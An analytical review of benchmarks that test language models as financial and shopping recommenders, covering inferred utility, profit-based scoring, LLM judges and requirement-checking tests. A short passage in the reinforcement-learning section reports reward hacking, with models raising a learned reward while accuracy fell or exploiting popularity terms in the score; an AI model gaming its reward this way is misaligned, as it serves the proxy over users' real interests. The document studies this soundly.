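- the share the user bought;
- a ranking by the user's inferred utility;
- a ranking by recent returns, which investors call momentum;
- a ranking by risk, weighted by how much this user seems to mind it.

One of the invented advisers follows the utility ranking, one follows recent returns and one follows the risk ranking.

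### The utility formula

The inferred utility of a share to a particular investor is:

utility = return − λ × variance − γ × largest fall

All three quantities cover the previous seven days. Return is the average return, variance measures how much the returns varied, and the largest fall is the biggest drop from a peak to a later low. Wang and colleagues standardise each quantity across the ten shares, so a return of 1 is one standard deviation above that day's average share. The weights λ and γ represent how strongly the investor dislikes volatility and large losses, respectively. The method assumes that both weights stay the same through all 23 decisions.

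Three hypothetical shares show how the weights affect the ranking. A has risen fast but unsteadily, B has risen a little with few swings, and C has swung the least but performed badly.

| Share | Return | Variance | Largest fall | Utility, λ = γ = 0 | Utility, λ = γ = 0.5 | Utility, λ = γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
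| C | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.55 | 0.1 |

An investor who doesn't mind risk at all has λ and γ of zero and should prefer A. With both weights at 0.5, A's utility is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0. B gains from being less risky than average, so its utility is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.55 and it ranks first. A very cautious investor, with both weights at 1, would rank even C above A.

### Working back from choices to weights

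Nobody asks the investor for λ and γ. The researchers find them by *inverse optimisation*. Ordinary optimisation starts with a utility function and looks for the best choice, whereas inverse optimisation starts with the choices and looks for the utility function that would best explain them. In Conv-FinRe it works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at λ and γ, and calculate the utility of every share at each of the 23 decisions.
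2. Turn the utilities into probabilities of purchase with the formula from the popular-and-niche model: e^utility for a share, divided by the sum over all ten.
3. Take the probability of each share the investor did buy, add up the logarithms and reverse the sign. The total is small if the guess makes the real purchases likely.
4. Add a penalty of α(λ² + γ²), where α is a number set by the researchers.
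5. Adjust λ and γ until the result is as small as possible.

Among the three invented shares, the investor has a 29% chance of choosing B if both weights are zero and a 52% chance if both are 0.5. Each purchase of B is therefore evidence for 0.5 over zero.

With only 23 choices, a few odd purchases could produce extreme weights, and the penalty guards against this. But it also pulls both weights towards zero, where only returns count. In this example, an investor faces the same three shares ten times and buys A three times, B five times and C twice. The table holds λ and γ equal to keep the arithmetic short.

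| α | Fitted λ and γ | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | −0.02 | 0.56 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.49 | −0.65 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.32 | −0.98 |

With the strongest penalty, the supposed utility ranking puts A first, even though this investor bought B most often. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on the size of α, but Wang and colleagues report neither α nor the weights they fitted for their ten participants.

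### How the language models did

The utility score is NDCG, with each item's inferred utility as its value. The last three columns of the table give the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a model's ranking and each of the three advisers' rankings.

| Model | Utility NDCG | User's choice first | τ with utility | τ with recent returns | τ with risk ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.73 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
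| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 42% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 37% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 54% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Llama had the best utility score but put the user's choice first only 36% of the time. XuanYuan3, a version of Llama 3 trained further on financial text, did so 54% of the time but had one of the lowest utility scores. Wang and colleagues see a trade-off between giving rational advice and matching what users do.

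The trade-off is less clear across all seven models. GPT-4o beats DeepSeek on both measures, and the correlation between utility score and first-place rate is about −0.5, which could easily be chance with so few models. The margins of error on the first-place rates, about three percentage points, match what you get by treating all 230 decisions as independent. Since the decisions come from only ten people, the true uncertainty is larger. The paper also doesn't report how often the utility ranking itself puts the user's choice first, which would show how much the two references conflict.

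The differences in utility score are larger than they look because a random order already scores 0.73. Llama covers 89% of the distance from random to perfect, and XuanYuan3 covers 70%.

The random score also shows that the published method is incomplete. Standardised utilities average zero across the ten shares, so a random order should score about zero under the paper's formula. The software probably shifts the utilities so that none is negative, which would raise the scores and bring them closer together. In the three-share example with λ and γ at 0.5, ranking by returns scores 0.26 under the published formula. If we add 0.55 to every utility, so that the worst share has a utility of zero, the same ranking scores 0.86 and a random order scores 0.81.

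Wang and colleagues also ran the models with and without the conversation history. The history raised the utility scores of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Qwen3, with clear gains for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek during the first ten decisions. The scores of GPT-4o and Llama hardly changed, while those of Qwen2.5 and XuanYuan3 fell. The researchers conclude that these last two models copy noisy behaviour instead of learning stable preferences.

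I find this the most informative comparison in the paper because each model serves as its own control. The falls are more convincing than the rises. The history contains past recommendations from the adviser who follows the utility ranking, so a model could improve by imitating that adviser without learning anything about the investor. (The task description suggests that models also see the advisers' current recommendations, but the input formula lists only past conversations.) Qwen2.5 and XuanYuan3 received the same advice and still moved away from it, probably towards the investor's earlier purchases. Testing a simple rule that recommends whatever the investor bought last time would show how much of their 50% and 54% comes from repetition, but the paper's only baseline is random order.

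### Inferred utility and last week's returns

Llama's correlation is 0.74 with the utility ranking and 0.73 with recent returns. The two figures are within 0.03 of each other for every model in the table. A model could get nearly all of its utility score by recommending stocks that rose last week.

A correlation of 0.74 means Llama put about 87% of pairs of shares in the same order as the utility ranking, and it agreed with the returns ranking on almost as many. Llama must disagree with one of the two rankings wherever they differ, so they can differ on at most about 27% of pairs, and perhaps on far fewer. Wang and colleagues attribute the overlap to rising markets, in which shares with high recent returns dominate the utility calculation. The penalty could also contribute by keeping the weights on risk small. One can't tell which matters more without the fitted weights, and the paper has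 no score for a rule that sorts by last week's returns.

Recent returns would be a questionable input even if the weights were fitted perfectly. In the usual economic theory, investors weigh risk against the return they expect in future. Conv-FinRe instead uses the average return over the past seven days, which is almost useless for predicting future returns. Suppose a share gains 0.04% a day in the long run, or about 10% a year, and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%. The average of seven daily returns then has a standard error of about 0.76 percentage points, nineteen times the long-run daily gain, so most of the difference between two shares' weekly returns is luck.

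The benchmark also ignores how shares perform after a model recommends them. All four references use past choices or known prices, so a model that recommended shares just before they collapsed could still get a perfect score. This avoids penalising models for bad luck, but it fits poorly with the researchers' complaint that investors are short-sighted, since their own measure of rational advice is based on the previous week.

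### Correcting choices with the same choices

Conv-FinRe infers its utility reference from the same purchases the reference is supposed to correct. The reference can still help, because pooling a person's choices can remove random errors. If a cautious investor buys Tesla once on a whim and steadier shares the other 22 times, the fitted weights will mostly reflect those 22 purchases, and the Tesla purchase will look like an exception.

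Conv-FinRe's method can't remove errors that a person makes consistently. Suppose an investor always buys A because fast-rising shares are exciting, and always regrets it. The fit would push λ and γ below zero, and nothing in the published method prevents this. With both at −0.5, A has a utility of 2, B of −0.15 and C of −1.85. The "rational" adviser would then recommend A more strongly than an adviser who looked only at returns.

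The method can also attribute preferences to someone who has none. Its formula gives returns a weight of 1 for everybody, so it can't describe a person who ignores last week's returns. In the three-share example, suppose we again hold λ and γ equal and leave out the penalty. Someone who chose by rolling a die, and so bought each share equally often, would get a value of about 0.5 for both. The method would therefore describe this person as a moderately cautious investor who ought to buy B.

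The weights also depend on information a real adviser wouldn't have. The researchers fit them to all 23 decisions and then use them to score each one, so the reference for the fifth decision already reflects the fifth purchase and the eighteen that followed. The model under test doesn't see the later purchases directly, but the utility adviser's recommendations draw on them.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

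Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general form of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because the planner can be a rule that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

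An investor who buys A every day might therefore:

- want high returns, not mind risk, and choose well;
- want safety, but mistake a recent rise for a sign of it;
- want to lose money, and be bad at it;
- want nothing in particular, and tap the first share on the screen.

Observing more of a person's behaviour won't settle the matter, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. In the two-selves model, by contrast, session lengths couldn't separate a feed's span from its moreishness, but other data could help.

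Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule, or that they want exactly whatever they do. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't even distinguish a preference from its opposite.

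A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which biases people have and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include such details. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

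It is still possible to learn what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, called normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann also accept that revealed preference is often a good enough approximation. But anyone who infers utility from behaviour has to add assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and the inferred utility depends on those assumptions.

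Conv-FinRe's formulas assume that investors care about return, variance and the largest fall over the past week, weigh these in a fixed way, and depart from their preferences only at random. Armstrong and Mindermann criticise the assumption of random errors, known as noisy rationality, because people's errors are often systematic. If someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, a method that assumes random errors will treat the mistake as a preference.

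### Asking the investors

The best evidence for the fitted weights comes from the participants' own ratings. Financial experts turned each person's λ and γ into a short description of their attitude to risk. Each participant then rated how well theirs matched their reasoning and emotions when choosing shares, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (perfectly). The average rating was 7.8, with little variation between people.

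This checks the method against evidence from outside the purchase data. If the method had classed cautious people as risk-takers, they would presumably have noticed. The check also makes it less likely that the fitted weights are mostly noise.

But people often accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate. A sentence such as "you like growth but worry about sudden losses" would suit most investors. The researchers could have checked for this by also showing each participant somebody else's description. If those descriptions had scored 7 as well, the 7.8 would be little evidence that the test had captured what each investor wanted.

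The question also asked how people had made their choices, rather than how they would like to make them. An investor who chases rising shares and regrets it could truthfully give 9 out of 9 to a description of that behaviour. The rating is evidence that the weights describe how people behave, but measuring utility by the user's considered standards would require a different question.

The researchers had already asked investors about their financial capacity and attitudes to risk, but they used the answers to write the opening interviews, not to set λ and γ. They could have compared each person's fitted weights with these answers without collecting more data. A mismatch would have shown which investors' purchases might not reflect what they say they want.

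### Judging recommendations by profit

A simpler way to judge investment advice is by whether it makes money. *FAR-Trans* (Sanz-Cruzado, Droukas and McCreadie, 2024), a public dataset from a European bank, made this possible on a large scale. It covers 29,090 customers, 388,049 transactions in shares, bonds and funds on offer to Greek investors between 2018 and 2022, and the prices of about 800 assets.

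The researchers tested eleven recommendation algorithms at 61 dates, two weeks apart. At each date, each algorithm used only earlier data to recommend ten assets to each customer. The researchers then scored each list over the following six months in two ways. NDCG measured how well the list matched what the customer bought, and return on investment measured what the customer would have earned by investing equal amounts in all ten assets.

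| Method | NDCG, purchases as key | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.011 | 0.71% |
| Random forest, trained on prices | 0.024 | 2.59% |
| Most popular assets | 0.271 | 0.06% |
| LightGCN, trained on purchases | 0.340 | 0.04% |
| What similar customers bought | 0.160 | 1.19% |
| Whole market, equal amounts | – | 0.79% |

LightGCN, a collaborative filtering method, predicted purchases best but made the least money. At these average rates, €1,000 would grow in six months to about €1,166 with the price-based method and €1,002 with LightGCN. Recommending assets at random would have earned more than recommending what customers were likely to buy.

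Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues (2025) examine the reasons in *Investors Are (Not) Always Right*. They prove that the two kinds of score are unrelated across all possible customers. A good match with purchases can therefore indicate profit only if real customers are good investors. In one example, a customer later buys four of the five recommended assets, and the list scores 0.87 on NDCG but loses 5.6%.

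In the bank's data, with twelve algorithms and about 1.5 million scored lists, the correlation between NDCG and monthly return was −0.13. That is weak, but it would have to be clearly positive for purchases to work as an answer key. The correlation ranged from −0.65 to 0.4 depending on the date. Whether customers were beating the market predicted its sign about 85% of the time, while whether the market rose or fell predicted it only about half the time.

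Customers earned an average of 0.18% a month, less than the market. The paper gives the market's average as 0.79% in one table and 0.43% in another. Customers beat the market for part of 2020 but fell well behind it when the pandemic began, losing up to 6% a month when the market lost at most 3%.

To test this explanation, Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues simulated customers who always bought from among the 50 assets that were about to do best. With these customers the correlation became positive but was only 0.13, so matching purchases would be a weak guide to profit even if every customer had perfect foresight.

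An investor can have good reasons to accept a lower return. Someone who needs the money next year should hold safer assets, and others may buy shares because they like the company. But safety doesn't seem to explain these results, because the assets that the purchase-based methods recommended were considerably more volatile than the market average. Customers probably got lower returns and took more risk than if they had spread their money evenly.

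Profit is also a flawed measure of utility. A score based only on returns ignores volatility, and the price-based methods recommended the most volatile assets, with more than twice the market's average volatility. Such a score would rate the same list equally good for a retired couple and a young speculator. The six-month period is arbitrary too, because many of these customers held their assets for longer, most commonly for 15 to 18 months. When the researchers tried periods from one to twelve months, the overall correlation stayed slightly negative, but the results for particular dates changed considerably. The researchers also tuned all the algorithms for profit using some dates in the test period, which may inflate the returns.

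Profit is independent of the investor's choices, but it doesn't reflect the individual investor. Conv-FinRe's utility does, but it is inferred only from those choices and past prices. One could combine the two measures by taking returns over the following months and subtracting a penalty for risk, based on how much risk investors say they can tolerate. FAR-Trans includes a risk profile for each customer from a 25-question bank questionnaire, though the bank had to estimate the profile from other data for about a quarter of customers.

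### Judging advice by life-cycle theory

Life-cycle theory gives economists a more complete standard for financial decisions. It covers how a person should save, spend and invest over a lifetime when income and returns are uncertain. Broadly, people should keep their spending steady even when their income varies, saving while they work and drawing on those savings in retirement. They should also hold a diversified fund instead of individual shares, and usually reduce the proportion of their savings in shares as they get older.

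In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used this theory to judge GPT-5.2. They asked roughly 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they drew a message from someone in similar circumstances, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulated person followed the advice, and chance events changed their income and returns before the next year began.

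Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to the theory. One-third of respondents own no shares, whereas over 99% of the simulated people held shares at some point. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents have under $10,000 in savings, but nearly everyone who followed the advice had a substantial reserve by age 30. Little of the money went into individual shares, gold or cryptocurrency. The advice to save more suggests that GPT-5.2 mostly didn't pursue engagement by confirming people's biases and telling them what they want to hear, which Choukhmane and colleagues say one might have expected of models.

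The same standard also exposed specific faults in the advice, such as its reliance on round numbers. 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. When simulated people lost their jobs, the model had them cut their spending by about half, even if they had savings to live on. It also let the balance between shares and safer assets drift with the market instead of restoring it. Some of the faults came from what people asked, because the advice smoothed spending better and used fewer round numbers when the researchers replaced the public's messages with a detailed prompt of their own, although the drift remained.

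In the study, the researchers also solved an inverse problem like the one in Conv-FinRe, but inferred preferences from the adviser's recommendations. They looked for the patience and risk aversion that would make GPT-5.2's advice optimal. The implied risk aversion was within the normal range, but the implied discount factor, the weight on next year's spending relative to this year's, was 1.044. A normal person's would be a little below 1. At 1.044, spending forty years from now counts more than five times as much as spending today.

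Taken literally, the high discount factor implies that the model gives advice as if its users were extraordinarily patient. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be correcting for people's tendency to save too little. Its cautious withdrawals suggest another explanation, that it may be bad at planning retirement. The recommendations alone can't show which explanation is right, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. With the detailed prompt, the discount factor fell to 0.99, which suggests that the higher figure was partly due to missing information.

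Life-cycle theory provides a standard that doesn't depend on a particular user's recent behaviour, so it can identify mistakes that almost everybody makes. But the standard comes from economists, and someone who would rather spend more while young and live modestly later isn't necessarily making a mistake. The theory allows for this preference only if the researcher knows how patient that person is. The comparison also assumes that people follow the advice completely.

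### Errors that Conv-FinRe can and can't detect

Suppose an investor says in the interview that she wants to protect her savings, then buys Tesla at all 23 decisions because its price has been moving fast. A model that recommends Tesla matches her purchases, so it gets a perfect score on the behavioural reference. The weights fitted to her choices will imply that she doesn't mind volatility or even likes it, so the model will probably score well on the utility reference too. Profit would depend on how Tesla's price moved next. Keeping her savings in a single share goes against life-cycle theory, but a model in Conv-FinRe can't recommend a fund because it can only rank the ten companies.

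The benchmark would work better if she had bought Tesla only three times and calmer shares otherwise. It could then identify a model that ranked Tesla first just because it was her latest purchase. Conv-FinRe is useful for detecting models that give too much weight to occasional lapses, and the comparison with and without history seems to have found two such models. Its scores can't show that a model can infer an investor's attitude to risk until someone separates utility from recent returns, and they don't show that the investor would end up better off.

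The researchers could fix some of this with the data they already have. They could fit λ and γ to the first twelve decisions and score models on the remaining eleven, leave the utility adviser out of the conversations, and report results separately for the days when the utility and returns rankings disagree most. But to find investors' consistent mistakes, someone would have to ask the ten participants which purchases they would make again.

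## Shopping and travel tests scored against baskets, stated requirements or welfare

Conv-FinRe derives investors' utility from the same purchases that it is meant to correct. Four other tests from 2026 use different standards: the products that a shopper chose within one week, a list of requirements, experts' scores, and a formula that subtracts the cost of getting to an outing from its value. However, the tests that rely least on clicks and purchases also have the least contact with real users.

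### A week's shopping as the answer key

Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026), in *RecoAtlas*, test language models as shopping assistants. A model receives a request, for instance from someone who wants to take up the guitar. It searches a catalogue and assembles products that belong together, such as a guitar, a tuner, a strap and spare strings. The researchers build the answer key first and the request afterwards:

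1. They go through one customer's history and find the seven days with the most different products that the customer bought or rated at least four stars. They keep three to seven of these products, from at least two subcategories.
2. They show the set to GPT-5.6 three times, in varying order, and ask whether a single project plausibly explains every product. The set needs at least two passes.
3. A language model writes a request of 12 to 55 words that fits the set without listing it, and another call to a model checks the fit.

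The model under test receives only the request and the number of products to return. Its score is the share of the reference products that it finds, so finding one of five scores 20%.

The model can call a search tool, one that suggests products to go with those already found, and one that flags near-duplicates. Aouali and colleagues compared two versions of the search and suggestion tools. The semantic version matches text descriptions, while the other also learned from customers' behaviour, including which products the same person chose within seven days. Qwen3.8-27B handled 1,960 requests for musical instruments with each version, once with reasoning first and once without. Using only the request and short product descriptions, GPT-5.6 then judged how directly each set of products met the request.

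| Tools | Reasoning | Reference products found | Judge's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | On | 8.05% | 0.872 |
| Trained on behaviour | On | 11.61% | 0.864 |
| Semantic | Off | 6.39% | 0.868 |
| Trained on behaviour | Off | 9.20% | 0.864 |

With reasoning on, the behaviour-trained tools found 44% more of the reference products. The judge's scores differed by 0.008 in the other direction, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.019. A developer who chose between the tools by the judge's scores would have had no reason to pick the ones that better match what people buy. A judge can confirm that a strap and a tuner suit a beginner, but it doesn't know whether beginners buy them. They may find them too expensive or prefer another brand. (An earlier version of the benchmark reported that judges preferred the semantic tools. The newer figures establish neither a preference nor that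 the two versions are equally good.)

The judge's scores left little room to show a difference, because 0.87 is equivalent to about 3.5 on the original scale of 0 to 4. The recovery measure is also strict, because a catalogue may contain hundreds of suitable straps and the answer key accepts only one. A set could please the customer and still score zero, so a recovery rate of 11.61% doesn't mean that the other 88% of recommendations were bad.

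Some of the gain comes from how the researchers made the answer key. They trained the tool that suggests accompanying products on pairs that one person chose within seven days, and they used the same window for the key. Training and test users were different people, so the tool couldn't memorise the answers, but any oddity of the seven-day rule affects both the training data and the key. The Amazon data are reviews without order numbers, so if somebody reviews a year's purchases in one evening, they will appear to have bought them together, unless GPT-5.6 rejects the combination as implausible.

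Aouali and colleagues call the trained tools "utility-aligned" and describe behaviour as a proxy for utility, but the answer key is still a behavioural reference. Suppose a beginner buys a £600 guitar, an amplifier and two pedals, then gives up after a month. A model that recommends the same things gets full marks, while one that suggests a £150 guitar and a book of lessons gets none. The four-star minimum improves on a bare sales record by removing products that disappointed the buyer straight away, but she may well have left five stars in the first week. The benchmark can't detect regret, overspending or a better product she never came across.

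The filter also biases the test toward customers whose purchases GPT-5.6 rates as coherent, since a customer whose purchases make sense only to her will probably fail the coherence check. A model from the same family then judges relevance.

### Language models as judges of recommendations

Judges remain attractive because they are cheap and can assess items that nobody has bought yet. Two streaming companies have checked the judges against real users.

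At Netflix, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, labelled a homepage row of titles a "play" if the viewer played something from it and a "skip" if the viewer scrolled past it to reach the row they played from. They gave a capable language model the viewer's history and asked it to argue for both outcomes. After they removed pairs in which either argument contained a factual error, 960 of 1,246 pairs (77%) remained. For one viewer, the model accurately cited a recent run of light-hearted films to argue for "play" and a long-standing taste for intense drama to argue for "skip". A well-reasoned explanation from a language model judge is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right.

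A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicted "play" three times as often as "skip" on data with equal numbers of each. When the researchers reworded the question to ask whether the viewer would skip the row, the ratio rose to twenty. They then trained the model to favour the argument that matched the real outcome over the opposite one. The bias nearly vanished, and the model's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives plays and skips equal weight, rose by 32%. It now matched Netflix's existing prediction system for offline evaluation.

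Training the judge on plays also removes the reason for wanting an independent judge. If viewers regularly play something they later regret, the trained judge will learn to rate it highly, so it is reliable only as a predictor of behaviour. An untrained judge is independent of behaviour but can produce a case for either side.

*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Spotify study, compared a language model's judgments with listeners' own. GPT-4.1 wrote a profile of each of 47 people from 90 days of listening, then judged podcast episodes from two recommenders. The listeners also judged the episodes and could play a segment of each. The model agreed with the listener about which recommender was better in 66% of cases, though with only 47 people the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 80%. A simple comparison of texts agreed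 with the listener 51% of the time.

The model wrongly approved episodes more often than it wrongly rejected them. Of all its judgements on episodes, 17% were approvals of episodes that the listener had not endorsed. It also rated the recommenders as equal only once, whereas listeners did so eight times. A company that relied on the model might replace one recommender with another that its users like no better.

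*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) suggests testing a judge in two separate ways. It has a model rate items that users have already rated, measures the average error per item, and checks whether the model's ratings put competing recommenders in the same order as the users' ratings do. A judge that overrates every recommender's items by the same amount could fail the first check and pass the second. Passing the second is enough for choosing between systems, but not for training one, because training uses the score of each individual recommendation.

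### Training on a learned score

Aouali and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on 2,028 shopping requests. The model wrote four reports for each request, and the training made it more likely to produce reports like those that scored above the group's average. In one version, the reward was the share of reference products the model had found. In the other, it was the score of a learned reward model, which estimates how well a whole set of products suits a request.

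The reward model learned from pairs. One member of each pair was a real request with its reference set, and the other was a false match, with some products replaced or the request swapped. Training reduced this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of the real match − score of the false match)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the real match scores much higher. The table gives the share of reference products found on 1,960 new requests in each domain.

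| Model | Clothing (H&M) | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.11% | 6.07% |
| Trained on the answer key | 1.30% | 10.40% |
| Trained on the learned reward | 1.95% | 9.00% |

On clothing, the learned proxy beat the quantity it stands in for, probably because the answer key rarely gives any feedback there. If a key has five products and hits are independent, only about 20% of groups of four clothing reports would contain a hit at the untrained rate, compared with about 71% for instruments. In a group without a hit, every valid report would earn the same reward from the key, so the model would learn nothing about which products to choose. The learned reward can still give different scores to those reports, which matters much more for clothing.

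On instruments, where the key does give regular feedback, the proxy produced about two-thirds of the improvement that direct training did. This is what one would expect from a roughly accurate proxy, which helps when the real target is too sparse to learn from but works less well than direct training when the target gives regular feedback. The comparison is limited because each policy used a single random seed, and some of the improvement may come from producing valid reports, since invalid ones score zero. Both rewards also represent the same baskets, so the experiment tests whether a learned score loses information about behaviour but can't show whether either kind of training leaves shoppers better off.

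Neither version did worse than the untrained model, but other researchers have seen that happen. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, tested a reward based on a conventional recommender's scores and found reward hacking, with the reward rising as accuracy fell. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) offers an explanation: a ranking model trained on past data scores unfamiliar outputs unreliably, so a system can find outputs that score highly without being any better.

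Accuracy can also stay the same while something else goes wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, first trained a small language model to predict people's next product on Amazon. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using the scores of a collaborative filtering model as the reward. To see what the training exploited, they split each score in two:

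score of a product for a user = the product's average score over all users + this user's deviation from that average

In an invented example, a bestselling moisturiser has an average score of 5 across users and a specialist cream has an average of 2. For a user with sensitive skin, the bestseller scores 5.2 and the cream 4.8. The full score ranks the bestseller first, although this user's interest in the cream is far more unusual (2.8 above average, against 0.2 for the bestseller). Li and colleagues trained models on the full score, on the average alone and on the user's deviation from the average alone. The table shows their results for beauty products, with 15,750 test users.

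| Reward | Hit rate (top 10) | Different products in first place |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 8.51% | 1,317 |
| Random numbers | 8.49% | 1,313 |
| Full score | 8.43% | 837 |
| Product averages only | 3.18% | 32 |
| User deviations only | 8.13% | 1,830 |

Training on the full score hardly changed the overall hit rate, but the number of different products ranked first fell by 36%. The collaborative filtering model doesn't explain this fall by itself, because it put 3,407 different products first when it ranked the catalogue directly. The language model learned to rely on the part of the score that is the same for every user. But for users whose next product was moderately popular, the hit rate dropped by between 9% and 56% across the four settings tested.

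This resembles the popular-and-niche model, in which an average hides what happens to people with less common tastes. Dividing each deviation by how much that product's scores usually vary raised the count further, to 1,915, at a hit rate of 8.18%. But greater variety doesn't necessarily make recommendations more useful, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that broader exposure alone doesn't establish fairness. The correction also can't add information that the original scores lack. A method may get better at optimising a learned evaluator while inheriting its blind spots (*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, 2026).

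### Requirements that a program can check

If a user's wishes are specific enough, a program can check recommendations against them without relying on purchases or judges. *τ-Rec* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) contains 60 tasks about choosing a film from a catalogue of 153 releases from 2025 and 2026. A task might describe a tired parent who wants a comedy under two hours, rated PG-13 or milder, on a streaming service the family already has. A language model plays the parent, and the model under test talks to it, searches the catalogue and submits one film. A program then checks the film's length, genre, age rating and availability.

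Each requirement has a label that determines whether and when the simulated user states it. The user volunteers some requirements at the start and reveals others only when asked. It never states the hidden ones, but it rejects suggested films that violate them. Submitting a film ends the conversation, so the model can discover a hidden requirement only by suggesting a film before submitting one.

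The program also checks that the model does not recommend a film the user has already seen, discloses sponsored placement and keeps adult material from younger users. In five tasks no film meets all the requirements, and the model passes only if it says so. Training a recommender on engagement would not reward several of these behaviours.

Narasimhan and Narasimhan ran every task four times and measured how often a model succeeds in all of *k* attempts. The score for a task is the fraction of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. A model that succeeds in three of four runs scores 3/4 for one attempt, 3/6 for two and 0 for four. The last three columns of the table give the success rate for one attempt, grouped by how the requirements are revealed.

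| Model | One attempt | All four | All volunteered | Some only on asking | Some hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum reasoning | 57% | 35% | 87% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 55% | 35% | 89% | 52% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 35% | 92% | 52% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42% | 25% | 71% | 41% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 14% | 50% | 29% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 12% | 48% | 28% | 7% |

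The highest rate of success on all four attempts was 38%, from DeepSeek with a smaller reasoning budget. The margins of error on these scores are at least ten percentage points, so the top few models are hard to tell apart. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, a model with a 57% success rate would succeed four times in a row only 11% of the time. The actual figure was 35%, so models solve some tasks dependably and fail others nearly every time.

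Performance dropped sharply when requirements were hidden rather than volunteered, which suggests that the models search well but are poor at asking users what they need. Even the DeepSeek model averaged fewer than two turns before it recommended something. Gemini made no recommendation in 67% of runs. Qwen tended to commit too early, and in 21% of runs it recommended films that weren't on the user's streaming services. A hit rate would not have distinguished these faults. Later models may do much better.

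The score doesn't depend on clicks or purchases, and anyone can recompute it. But it is a narrow measure of stated preference, because the simulated user's softer wishes, such as a liking for recent films, don't count towards it. A film can be 95 minutes long, suitable for children and available on Netflix, and still be bad. Some tasks set a minimum average public rating, but that reintroduces the defects of ratings. Because the researchers wrote the requirements themselves, the test can't detect when a user asks for the wrong thing.

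### Experts who score several qualities

Experts can assess qualities that a program can't check. For *HELM*, Mehta (2026) recruited 12 people with graduate-level training in film studies, library science or the culinary arts. They scored film, book and restaurant recommendations in 847 scripted scenarios, rating several points under each of five headings from 1 to 5. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five heading scores (the fifth root of their product), so that one very low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. The table compares GPT-4 with a conventional collaborative filtering system that explained its choices using fixed templates.

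| Quality | GPT-4 | Collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the user's aims | 4.18 | 3.24 |
| Explanations | 4.21 | 2.87 |
| Natural conversation | 4.35 | 2.45 |
| Trust and openness | 3.89 | 3.52 |
| Fairness and diversity | 3.12 | 3.48 |
| Overall | 3.91 | 3.08 |
| Hit rate (top 10) | 0.298 | 0.312 |

The two systems had similar hit rates, but the experts scored them very differently. Across all scenarios, the correlation between hit rate and the overall score was 0.31, so hit rate accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the overall score. Mehta concludes that accuracy is an inadequate guide to the qualities people care about.

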